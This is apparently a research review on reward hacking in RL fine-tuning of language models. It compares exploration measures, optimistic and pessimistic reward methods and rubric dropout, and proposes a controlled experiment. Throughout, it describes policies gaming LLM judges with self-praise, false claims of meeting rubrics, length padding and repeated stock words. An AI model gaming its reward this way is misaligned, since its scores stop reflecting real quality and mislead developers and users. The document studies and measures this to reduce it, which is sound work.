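The main objection to this case comes from the two CHERRL runs in which the policy never hacked the reward. One run gave a bonus for a warm tone on VerInstruct, and the other for a three-part format on HealthBench. The bonus was 0.5, as in the other six runs, so its size can't explain the difference. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that both features were too rare in those kinds of response for the policy to discover and exploit them in the time available. They also suggest that features with low odds ratios need more exploration before hacking takes over. They didn't test either idea, and they didn't vary the clip or an entropy bonus.

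In the six runs that did hack, the slow part was amplifying the exploit rather than discovering it. An odds ratio above zero requires at least one successful response that contains the feature, so all of those exploits must have appeared within the first 60 steps, including the self-praise that reached the onset threshold only at step 460 or 478.

Clip-higher could shorten that delay if the upper clip were restricting the exploit's tokens. The difference between the two runs with "absolutely" also arose while the word was still rare. But rarity alone can't explain when hacking begins, because the initial frequency of hacking was a poor guide to onset in *SimHack*.

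There is a limit to how much an exploration measure can raise the chance that a run discovers an exploit the policy has yet to sample. Doubling the exploit's probability in every rollout can raise that chance by at most 25 percentage points, from 50% to 75%. Making the exploit eight times as likely can raise it by up to 65 points, from 26% to 91%. The gain is close to zero if the exploit is as common as stepping back and forth in Boat Race, or so rare that no realistic run would contain it.

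The starting model largely determines which exploits fall between these extremes. After 600 steps with the same judge, most of the fine-tuned policy's responses claimed to comply with the rubric, while hardly any of the distilled policy's did. An exploration measure that made such claims more likely could therefore have done more harm in the distilled policy.

Exploits that spread slowly can also be serious. In both CHERRL datasets, self-praise took the longest to reach the threshold and did the most damage, leaving the policy 8 points below its starting score on IFBench and almost 7 below on HealthBench. Stopping either run at step 400 would have prevented self-praise from reaching the threshold, but if clip-higher had brought onset forward by a quarter, hacking would have passed the threshold before step 360.

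## Whether the reward model is corrected while training runs

A developer who notices a policy praising its own answers can ask people to compare some of those responses with plain ones, retrain the reward model on the results, and continue the run. In almost all of the experiments so far, the reward model, judge or test stayed the same throughout, so an exploit that worked once kept working. If the reward changes in response to what the policy finds, early discovery may be an advantage. Much of the disagreement about exploration measures depends on whether one assumes that the reward stays fixed or is corrected during training.

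### One exploit in two loops

Suppose the starting model praises its own answer in 0.1% of responses. The reward model scores a plain answer 1.0 and a self-praising one 1.2, but the self-praising answer's true value on that scale is 0.

If the reward model is frozen, nothing in the training loop can lower the 1.2 reward it gives self-praise, so training reinforces self-praise whenever it appears. With a KL weight of 0.02, the optimal policy praises itself 96% of the time.

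Suppose annotators compare new responses as training goes on. If a plain answer is truly 1 point better than one with self-praise, they prefer the plain answer 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model refitted to enough of these comparisons scores self-praise 1 point below a plain answer. Self-praise then gets negative advantages, and the best policy almost never uses it.

About 20 comparisons between a plain and a self-praising answer put the estimated gap two standard errors from zero. The difficulty is getting them. Liu and colleagues give the information in one comparison, for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, as

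$$I=p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first response and Δφ is the difference between the two responses' features. If both responses praise themselves equally, the entry for self-praise in Δφ is zero, and the comparison gives no information about it. The table shows how many of 1,000 random pairs contain exactly one self-praising response.

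| Share of the policy's responses with self-praise | Both responses from the policy | One from the policy, one from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 180 | 101 |
| 96% | 77 | 959 |
| 99.99% | 0.2 | 999 |

While the exploit is rare, annotators hardly ever see it, so they usually can't correct it until it has begun to spread. An exploration measure that makes the exploit appear sooner also gets it labelled sooner. Once every response contains the exploit, pairs drawn from the policy are uninformative again because there are no responses without it to compare. Preserving variety therefore helps with both problems, though the later one is easier to solve by drawing one response in each pair from the starting model.

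How often the developer retrains the reward model also matters. The word "absolutely" went from 15% to 96% of rollouts in 30 steps. Against an exploit that fast, a reward model retrained every 100 steps acts like a frozen one most of the time.

### Optimism, and what XPO guarantees

In reinforcement learning theory, a learner that keeps receiving feedback can follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. It tries whatever would be best under the most favourable view that the data still allow. The reward is high if that view is right, and otherwise the feedback corrects it.

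*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) applies this to online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs of responses for annotators to label. A DPO policy implies a reward of β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), up to a constant, so each new batch of labels updates the policy and its implied reward together.

Ordinary online DPO relies on chance to produce new responses. Xie and colleagues prove that this can fail, using a problem with two responses where the starting model rarely gives the better one. For up to ½exp(1/(8β)) rounds of one comparison each, there is a fixed chance that every policy produced by training stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective. That is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

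Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\min_\pi\ \alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i)\;-\;\sum_{(y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big)$$

The second sum is the DPO loss over the labelled pairs. In the first, the ỹ_i are responses from the reference model, so the policy does better by making them less likely and moving probability elsewhere. To see why this counts as optimism, rearrange the earlier formula for the best policy:

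$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=r(y)-V$$

where V is the highest value of the KL-regularised objective on that prompt. For a response with a given reward, a lower probability implies a higher V. The added term therefore makes the policy act as if something better than the usual answers exists, as far as the labels allow.

XPO also takes one response of each pair from the policy and the other from the reference model, as in the last column of the table. Xie and colleagues report that taking both from the policy can stop the algorithm from exploring properly when β is small, even if the reference model covers the good responses well.

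Leaving out some logarithmic factors, the guarantee after T comparisons is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

Here J is the KL-regularised objective, R_max is the range of the reward, V_max limits how large the policy's implied rewards can be, and |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. C_cov measures how well a single distribution could cover everything those policies might write, and is at most 2 in the two-response problem. Halving the gap takes about four times as many comparisons. The bound no longer depends exponentially on 1/β, but it still depends exponentially on the reward range because of the Bradley–Terry model. That factor is 7.4 for a range of 1 and about 22,000 for a range of 5.

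The paper's first version also reported a preliminary experiment in which XPO matched other DPO variants using significantly less preference data. The version published in 2025 describes its focus as purely theoretical.

### The labels have to be right

The proof assumes that at least one of the policies under consideration is optimal and that the algorithm can find the minimum of its loss. The second assumption is doubtful for a language model because the added term makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to get harder as β shrinks. The proof also assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, and this assumption matters most for reward hacking.

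Random mistakes by annotators slow the correction of the reward model but don't prevent it. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes models in which each annotator has a reliability b and prefers one response to another with probability σ(b × the difference in reward). If b is 0.2 instead of 1, annotators prefer the plain answer to the self-praising one only 55% of the time, and detecting the gap takes about 400 comparisons instead of 20.

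More labels don't correct annotators' systematic mistakes. If annotators like self-praise, more labels only train the reward model to reward it more reliably. The theorem would still hold, but for the annotators' reward rather than the true one, so XPO would be an efficient way to find responses that fool them. The same is true when an LLM judge supplies the labels. Even if a developer samples new responses and collects new labels every day, a fixed judge's systematic mistakes go uncorrected, as they would with a frozen reward model.

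### The General Exploratory Bonus

The experiments in Li, Oh and Li (2025), *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, have exactly this arrangement. Their starting point is a criticism of the theory behind earlier bonuses, which train the reward model to fit the labels and also to make V large. With the usual KL penalty,

$$V=\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

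If r(y) is replaced with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the reward that a DPO policy implies, the sum becomes the sum of π(y), which is 1. V is then zero whatever the policy does, so the bonus has no effect. Other penalties give a worse result. Under the forward KL divergence, for example, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's responses. This average is highest when the policy equals the reference, so the bonus pulls the policy back to where it started instead of encouraging exploration. Li and colleagues explain that the penalty inside V keeps the imagined best policy near the reference, so the bonus raises rewards mainly for responses that the reference already produces often.

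The first part of this argument depends on the arbitrary constant in the implied reward. Adding c to that reward makes V equal to c, and Li and colleagues in effect set c to zero. Fixing the average reward of the reference model's responses at zero instead makes V equal to −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses, and making V large then gives XPO's added term. Li and colleagues accept that the earlier methods work in practice through approximations like this, and count XPO's bonus as a special case of their own.

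The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) makes the reward inside V depend on the reference model too, which cancels the pull. The bonus should raise a response's probability more, or lower it less, the rarer the response is under the reference model. With the usual KL penalty, the bonus can be the average of −π(y), 1/π(y) or arctanh(1 − π(y)) over the reference model's responses. In practice, the paper applies the bonus only to the rejected response in each pair, so that it doesn't reduce the probability of preferred ones.

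Two models trained for three rounds on labels from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The win rates compare each model with itself before training. The last two columns show only the Llama model's scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MATH-500. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judges responses to general instructions, with a correction for length.

| Method, from Li and colleagues | Mistral 7B, win rate | Llama 3 8B, win rate | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
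|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 | 25.7 | 67.6 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 | – | – |
| GEB, −π | 81.0 | 74.3 | 28.3 | 69.2 |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.0 | 74.8 | 26.1 | 68.4 |
| GEB, arctanh | 79.7 | 75.0 | 24.9 | 71.0 |

The gains are small. The arctanh version did best on two of the three Llama measures and worst on the third, where it fell below plain DPO, so these results give little reason to prefer one formula over another.

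In the last round, policies trained with the bonus sampled more responses to which the reference model assigns low probability, as intended. Their wording was hardly more varied, however. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.270 with DPO and between 0.269 and 0.274 with GEB. A reward model is also least reliable on unlikely responses, and Li and colleagues didn't measure reward hacking. Scores improved on MATH-500 and mostly on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the policies weren't merely exploiting the labelling model, but three rounds may be too few for much hacking to develop.

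### Pessimism when no labels are coming

A developer with a fixed reward model can use the same uncertainty in the opposite way, by subtracting it from the reward:

$$r_{\text{pess}}(y)=\hat r(y)-\lambda\,s(y)$$

where s(y) measures how uncertain the reward model is about a response and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

One way to get s is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Suppose five of them score a plain answer 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and a strange one 2.0, 0.5, 1.9, 0.4 and 1.2. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, but its standard deviation is 0.67 against 0.06. With λ at 1, subtracting the standard deviation gives the plain answer 0.94 and the strange one 0.53. An optimist would add it instead, giving the strange answer 1.87 and the plain one 1.06.

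An ensemble means training and running several models. A lighter method uses one reward model and estimates uncertainty from its last layer, where the score is a weighted sum of features. Adding up the information from all the training comparisons gives a matrix M, and the uncertainty about the difference between two responses is

$$s=\sqrt{\Delta\phi^{\top}M^{-1}\Delta\phi}$$

The uncertainty is large when the responses differ in a way that few training comparisons covered. Liu and colleagues give 4,096 features for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, so M is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of numbers and takes little memory. Pessimistic methods use this sort of uncertainty to decide what to avoid. Liu and colleagues also describe methods that use it to choose which comparisons to send to annotators.

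Neither method detects an error that the reward model is confident about. If annotators consistently preferred longer answers, all five models would overrate padding by similar amounts, and the last layer would have learned the same mistake from plenty of data, so neither method would show much uncertainty. Ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it, according to the title of one of two ensemble studies that Yang and colleagues cite in the paper discussed below.

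Pessimism doesn't need an explicit uncertainty estimate. Xie and colleagues mention concurrent work that trains on a fixed set of comparisons using a bonus like theirs with the sign flipped, which rewards the policy for keeping its usual answers likely. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the χ² divergence, which grows much faster than KL when a rare response becomes common. If a response's probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 50%, the KL divergence is about 5 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 25,000.

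The choice between optimism and pessimism depends on whether the reward model is corrected after a mistake. If accurate new labels are coming in, trying an overrated response uses a few comparisons but improves the reward model. Pessimism would avoid the response, leaving the error uncorrected and any good responses nearby underrated. If the reward model is frozen, the overrated response gets the same high score every time, so optimism has drawbacks and no benefit. A developer could also combine the two by exploring optimistically while labels are coming in, then training the final policy pessimistically on all the data collected.

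Clip-higher and the entropy bonus don't estimate the reward model's uncertainty, so they are neither optimistic nor pessimistic in this sense. They can supply varied responses for annotators to label, but they don't direct the policy towards the responses that would be most useful to label. None of these papers trains the same policy with and without an exploration measure against both a frozen and a retrained reward model, so the argument that retraining reverses the effect of exploration remains theoretical.

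### Changing the reward without new labels

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try something in between. They argue that a rubric is easy to exploit because it rewards the same criteria at every step. Their method ignores a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria when computing the reward, and draws a new selection at the next step. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same criteria so that their scores are comparable. Rubrics average nearly 30 criteria, and at least three are kept.

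In one experiment, Qwen3 models were trained with GRPO on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models on separate benchmarks (the gold score). Sonnet wasn't used as the training judge because it costs 20 times as much. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%.

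The table gives average gold scores over steps 400 to 600, well after the peak.

| Model, from Yang and colleagues | HealthBench-Hard: none / 30% / 50% dropped | ResearchQA: none / 30% / 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

The largest gains are 3.0 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7.0 on ResearchQA, reported in the paper's abstract as "up to 3%" and "7%". The HealthBench-Hard gain is shaky because it comes from one of two runs of the 4-billion-parameter medical model with the same dropout setting, and the other run averaged 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat a dropout setting for any other model. The ResearchQA result is more convincing because dropout helped at all three model sizes.

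Dropout slowed over-optimisation but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Peak scores were about equal with and without dropout in most settings, so a developer who could run the gold judge every 20 steps might do nearly as well without dropout by stopping training at the peak. Dropout kept its advantage in runs of two full passes through the data.

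Yang and colleagues compare their method to dropout in neural networks, which keeps a network from relying on any one unit. They show that, before GRPO rescales the scores, dropping criteria changes only the scale of the average advantage and adds noise, mostly for responses whose lead depends on a single criterion. The rescaling may matter more than they suggest, because it makes dropout favour broad improvements over narrow tricks. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 beats the others, which are all equal. If it leads on one criterion, dropping half the criteria removes its whole advantage half the time, so its average advantage is 1.94 instead of 3.87. If it leads on four criteria, at least one survives about 94% of the time, and the average is 3.63.

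By the same reasoning, near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each one with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A version that groups similar criteria and drops them together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the 2.8 comes from comparing it with the weaker of two repeated runs. It scored 0.3 points lower than the stronger run. Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the gold score slightly, presumably because too little of the rubric was left.

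The policies trained with dropout also kept more entropy. Between steps 300 and 600 on the science questions, entropy averaged 0.347 with ordinary dropout, 0.356 with grouped dropout and 0.295 without dropout. Without dropout, the responses had turned into templates of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Since the only deliberate change was to the reward, this is some evidence that low entropy can result from reward hacking as well as contribute to it. However, the noisier reward may have raised entropy by itself.

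Criterion dropout does not train the judge. A false claim to have met every requirement could still lead the judge to give too high a score on the remaining criteria, and a false statement that no criterion penalises will not lower the reward, whichever criteria are selected. Correcting these errors requires new labels, a better judge or a different rubric.

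## What published training recipes show, and the experiment that would separate the views

Developers already combine clip-higher with LLM judges in large training runs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually complete list of training settings. Fixed procedures score responses to maths, code and instruction-following prompts. For general chat, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters scores each response from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer.

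Every run sampled eight rollouts per prompt at temperature 1, with a lower clip of 0.2 and an upper clip of 0.272. The objective had no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Other settings differed between the models trained to reason at length ("Think") and the one trained to answer directly ("Instruct").

| Setting, from *Olmo 3* | 7B Think | 32B Think | 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that are general chat | 20% | 20% | 29% |
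| Updates per batch | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Maximum age of the weights that wrote a rollout, in steps | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Training steps | 1,400 | 750 | 450 |

*Olmo 3* reports that removing the KL penalty did not cause over-optimisation or unstable training. Performance had still not fully levelled off after 2,300 steps in a later version of the 32B Think run. But the developers tested algorithm changes mainly on maths, because runs were too long and expensive to try every combination (the 7B Think run initially took 15 days). The judge's scores rose throughout the 7B run, while the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score went from 50.6 to 52.1. That is mildly reassuring, but it is much weaker evidence than a gold reward tracked through training.

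Even if the chat gains are entirely real, the recipe can't show what clip-higher contributed. Most of the prompts had fixed checks, which may have limited how far the policy could drift towards pleasing the judge. The recipe also doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, so nearly tied rewards produce small advantages, which ordinary GRPO would scale up. A developer who added clip-higher to ordinary GRPO might therefore get a different result.

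We can't tell from the clip limits alone how often the clip took effect. With one update per batch and fresh rollouts, it never would. The Think runs used rollouts from slightly older weights, so the ratios could move away from 1, and some tokens may have reached the limits.

Comparing recipes doesn't help much either. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) also started from the 7B Think model before reinforcement learning and sampled eight rollouts at temperature 1. But it trained only on chat prompts, 12,000 of them, and used much smaller models, of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to score the responses. If one of the two policies hacked its reward more, the cause could be the judge, the missing maths, or several other differences.

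Results for the KL penalty show why settings need testing together. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) leaves the penalty out of its GRPO runs because adding it didn't improve performance. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty greatly improved win rates against human responses with an ordinary reward model. When the researchers fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic, the policy did better without the penalty. The effect of clip-higher could also depend on the reward.

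Some recipes include a check by other judges. *How2Everything* (2026) trained three models to write how-to instructions, using GRPO and its own judge. After 1,000 steps, that judge's scores had risen by 10.1 to 13.2 points. The gains were 8.8 to 11.1 points when GPT-5 was the judge, and 6.8 to 9.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the improvement therefore remained under the other judges. The rest could be due to reward hacking or to stricter marking by those judges. Either way, the effect of the exploration settings can't be determined without a second run that changes them.

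### An entropy bonus against a learned reward

A more controlled test comes from Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with advantages from RLOO and scores from a preference reward model. GPT-4o-mini then compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries, and its win rates served as the measure of real quality. Some runs had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. Others replaced it with an entropy bonus in the reward:

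$$\hat r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\frac{b}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and b took six values from 0.01 to 0.5. Without the division by length, the policy could increase its bonus by writing more. The bonus has the same form as Dai and colleagues' curiosity bonus, but without the cap.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which worked well with the KL penalty, policies trained with the entropy bonus quickly over-optimised at every value of b. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model trained stably and improved on its starting point, but it did about as well with b set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised at all six values of b, at 10⁻⁷ and at half that rate, and never beat its starting point. The largest model behaved more like the smallest.

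The entropy bonus rose during the runs that over-optimised and fell during the stable ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it protected against over-optimisation. To test whether the bonus was the cause, Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign, so that it rewarded certainty. At 10⁻⁶, this prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model when b was 0.05 or 0.1, and when b was 0.05 the win rate was competitive with the KL penalty's. It didn't prevent over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model at any setting they tried.

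They also tightened that model's clip from 0.2 to 0.0001, and it still over-optimised. Each batch got four passes, and a clip that tight blocks much of the effect of later updates, so large steps within a batch are probably not the main cause. Çağatan and Akgün blame the objective, because an entropy bonus doesn't pull the policy towards the reference as a KL penalty does.

These results make it hard to argue that a practical entropy bonus protects against a flawed reward model. They are weaker evidence against the theory, which requires a large weight on the entropy of whole responses. For a 50-token summary, dividing by length reduces the largest b to a weight of 0.01 and the smallest to 0.0002. The KL penalty's weight of 0.05 applied to the whole response, so it was at least five times as strong as the entropy bonus. A much larger bonus would test the theory more fairly, though it might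 just fill the summaries with junk.

The study gives limited support to the discovery case. A falling win rate doesn't show whether the policy found an exploit sooner or drifted into bad text that happened to score well with the reward model. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, and they acknowledge that chance may explain why the middle-sized model did worst. They didn't vary the upper clip separately.

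### Replacing the clip

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, changed the update rule instead. They replaced the clip with a penalty on the probability ratio ρ:

$$\rho A-\frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho-1)^2$$

When the advantage A is positive, this is highest at ρ = 1 + ε. Above that, the gradient lowers the ratio, whereas the ordinary clip only stops raising it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a reward model, with two rollouts per prompt and an open-source library's default settings.

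| Llama 3 8B, from Çağatan and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.52 | 5.22 | 59.59 |
| Clip, with KL penalty | 18.17 | 7.25 | 47.00 |
| Clip, no KL penalty | 16.39 | 8.15 | 44.12 |
| Ratio penalty, with KL penalty | 17.08 | 11.26 | 55.64 |
| Ratio penalty, no KL penalty | 16.08 | 11.55 | 54.20 |

Responses grew longer as the reward rose with the clip, but their length stayed stable with the ratio penalty. The choice between the two mattered more than whether the run had a KL penalty, both for the length-corrected AlpacaEval score and for IFEval, which tests whether a response follows precise instructions. Çağatan and colleagues describe the ratio penalty's AlpacaEval gains as genuine because the raw and corrected scores are consistent, but some of the gain probably still comes from length. With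 a KL penalty, the two scores differ by almost 6 points for the ratio penalty, compared with 11 for the clip.

In their maths runs, the ratio penalty also slowed the loss of entropy. If it did the same here, the policy with more entropy padded its responses less, which fits the view that entropy is protective. But the penalty also restrains every update, and a policy that changes less will learn fewer bad behaviours in the same number of steps.

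Unlike the ratio penalty, clip-higher preserves entropy by allowing larger updates on unlikely tokens. If entropy itself protects the policy, both methods should reduce reward hacking. If the benefit comes from smaller updates, clip-higher should increase reward hacking. Comparing the two methods in one experiment would help separate these explanations.

### The missing experiment

Such an experiment could use science questions with known answers, so that an answer check and a judge can score the same responses. It would train one starting model with three rewards: the answer check, a weak judge and a strong judge, with the answers hidden from both judges. For each reward, the researchers would try every combination of two upper clip limits (0.2 and 0.28), two entropy weights (zero and the largest that leaves the text coherent) and two KL weights (zero and 0.05). Running each of the 24 combinations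 with four random seeds would take 96 runs.

The lower clip should stay at 0.2, since Park and colleagues found that loosening it has the opposite effect on entropy from loosening the upper clip. Each batch needs several updates, or the clip will do nothing. Sampling should use temperature 1 and exclude no tokens, so that every exploit is possible from the start. As in *Olmo 3*, the algorithm shouldn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, because that would change the effective strength of the KL penalty from prompt to prompt.

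Four seeds per combination should be enough to estimate the effect of clip-higher on onset, because every run contributes to that comparison whatever its other settings. The two judges account for 64 runs, with 32 at each clip limit. In *SimHack*, where onset is the step at which half of the rollouts hack, five runs of a recipe predicted the median onset of five others with an average error of 24%. If that noise shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, a 25% change in onset would be two standard errors from zero with about 28 runs at each limit. Testing whether the KL penalty changes the effect of clip-higher is harder, since that estimate has twice the standard error. Chen and colleagues found that groups of 8 rollouts made training less stable, so groups of 16 would be a sensible choice.

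The experiment would need a manageable amount of compute for small models. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU hours for 325 runs on models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, or about 28 GPU hours per run. At that rate, 96 runs would take about 2,700 GPU hours, not counting the judges. Repeating the judge runs with a judge that receives corrections during training would add 64 runs, but would also test whether correction reverses the effect of exploration.

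### Planted exploits and a separate gold judge

To measure discovery, the researchers need to know how common an exploit is before training. They could plant exploits as CHERRL does, by having the judge add a bonus for a chosen feature. Three harmless phrases would be enough: one that appears in about 1 in 100 of the starting model's responses, one in about 1 in 10,000, and one in about 1 in 500,000.

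With 512 rollouts per step, the first phrase would appear almost immediately and the second after about 20 steps on average. The third would have a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 500 steps, or 64% if an exploration measure doubled its probability in every rollout. The runs with an answer check would not reward the phrases, so these runs would show whether an exploration measure alone makes the phrases more common.

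Planted phrases are much simpler than a judge's own errors, so the experiment should also track natural exploits such as padding, self-praise and false claims to have followed the instructions. A few runs with only one planted phrase each would show whether the phrases interfere with each other.

The gold reward should come from the answer check and a panel of judges never used in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) does part of this by training small policies with one judge and using a stronger judge only for evaluation.

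A separate judge may still share the training judge's weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues rewarded self-praise on their instruction-following prompts, the policy lost 8 points on IFBench, but its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5. They suspect that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the preferences the policy learned to exploit. Human raters should therefore also grade a sample of responses, including some from the most heavily hacked runs.

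### What to measure

The researchers should record the training step at which each exploit first appears. Many runs would never produce the rarest phrase, so the researchers should also calculate its probability under each saved version of the policy. This would show whether clip-higher or the entropy bonus makes a rare exploit more likely before the policy is first rewarded for it.

After discovery, a good measure of growth is the change in log-odds per step. If f is the share of rollouts with the exploit, and it changes from f₀ to f₁ over n steps, the growth rate is

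$$g=\frac{1}{n}\left[\log\frac{f_1}{1-f_1}-\log\frac{f_0}{1-f_0}\right]$$

In the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, once the word "absolutely" was common, its growth rate was 0.16 with reasoning and 0.15 without it. Over the first 40 steps, while the word was rare, the rate with reasoning was 0.07. Recording growth separately while an exploit is rare and after it becomes common would show which stage an exploration measure affects.

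The researchers should also record gold reward, token entropy and the diversity of whole responses, split by gold reward. The share of tokens that reach each clip limit would show whether the clip had any effect. They should also record how often the judge gives both responses in a pair the same reward, a measure that *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* uses to compare judges.

### Separating exploration from larger updates

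Clip-higher preserves entropy, but it also lets the policy change more in each batch. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026), which clips the probability ratios of whole responses, gives a bound on this change. If every ratio stays within ε of 1, the KL divergence from the previous policy is at most about ε²/(1 − ε), which is 0.05 nats at ε = 0.2 and 0.11 nats at ε = 0.28.

Clip-higher loosens only the upper limit, so its effect is smaller. At a single token position, if all ratios stay between 0.8 and 1.2, the divergence can't exceed 0.020 nats. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 increases that maximum by about 37%, to 0.028 nats. Real ratios can go past the limits, so these figures are only a guide to the size of the problem.

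Comparing runs at the same training step would therefore mix how fast a run raises the proxy reward with how much it exploits the judge. Suppose that at step 400 a run with the ordinary clip has a proxy reward of 0.70 and a gold reward of 0.55, while a run with clip-higher has 0.78 and 0.48. If the clip-higher run had already passed through 0.70 and 0.55 at step 280, it was only moving faster along the same curve, and the developer could have stopped it earlier. If its gold reward was 0.50 when its proxy reward reached 0.70, clip-higher made the policy exploit the judge more for the same score.

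The runs also need comparing at equal KL divergence from the starting model. This can also mislead, because more varied wording may add divergence without doing harm. A difference that appears whether the runs are matched on steps, divergence or proxy reward would be much more convincing than one that appears in only one of these comparisons.

Two more sets of runs would help separate the effects. One would keep the ordinary clip but raise the learning rate until the policy moved as far per step as it does with clip-higher. If hacking then started earlier by the same amount as it does with clip-higher, larger updates would be enough to explain the change. The other would replace the clip with the ratio penalty to test whether keeping entropy high with smaller updates reduces hacking.

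### What each view predicts

If exploration measures speed up discovery, they should make the planted phrases more likely before those phrases have earned any reward. The phrase that starts at 1 in 500,000 should appear in more runs, while the phrase that starts at 1 in 100 should be discovered at about the same step as before. If the rare phrases' probabilities stay the same and the rarest one appears in no more runs, the argument that these measures speed up discovery fails, even if gold reward falls earlier. Faster growth after discovery would still be a reason to avoid clip-higher, because it would mean that clip-higher speeds up amplification.

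If the protective case is right, gold reward should be higher at the same proxy reward and KL divergence. The benefit should also appear in runs without a KL penalty, and honest responses should remain fairly common after an exploit has spread. If entropy stays high but gold reward falls just as far at the same proxy reward, the protective case is wrong about token entropy. Its supporters could still argue that the diversity of whole responses protects a policy, so a fair test needs at least some runs in which that diversity rises.

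If the reward and the starting model determine the outcome, replacing the weak judge with the strong one should change gold reward far more than any exploration setting does. Whether a phrase takes over should also depend more on its starting frequency than on the clip. It would count heavily against this view if clip-higher changed gold reward as much as replacing the judge did, or if it regularly determined whether a run hacks at all.

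With enough runs, even a trivial effect of clip-higher would be statistically significant, so the researchers should decide beforehand how small an effect counts as "little". One reasonable threshold would be a quarter of the change in gold reward from replacing the judge.
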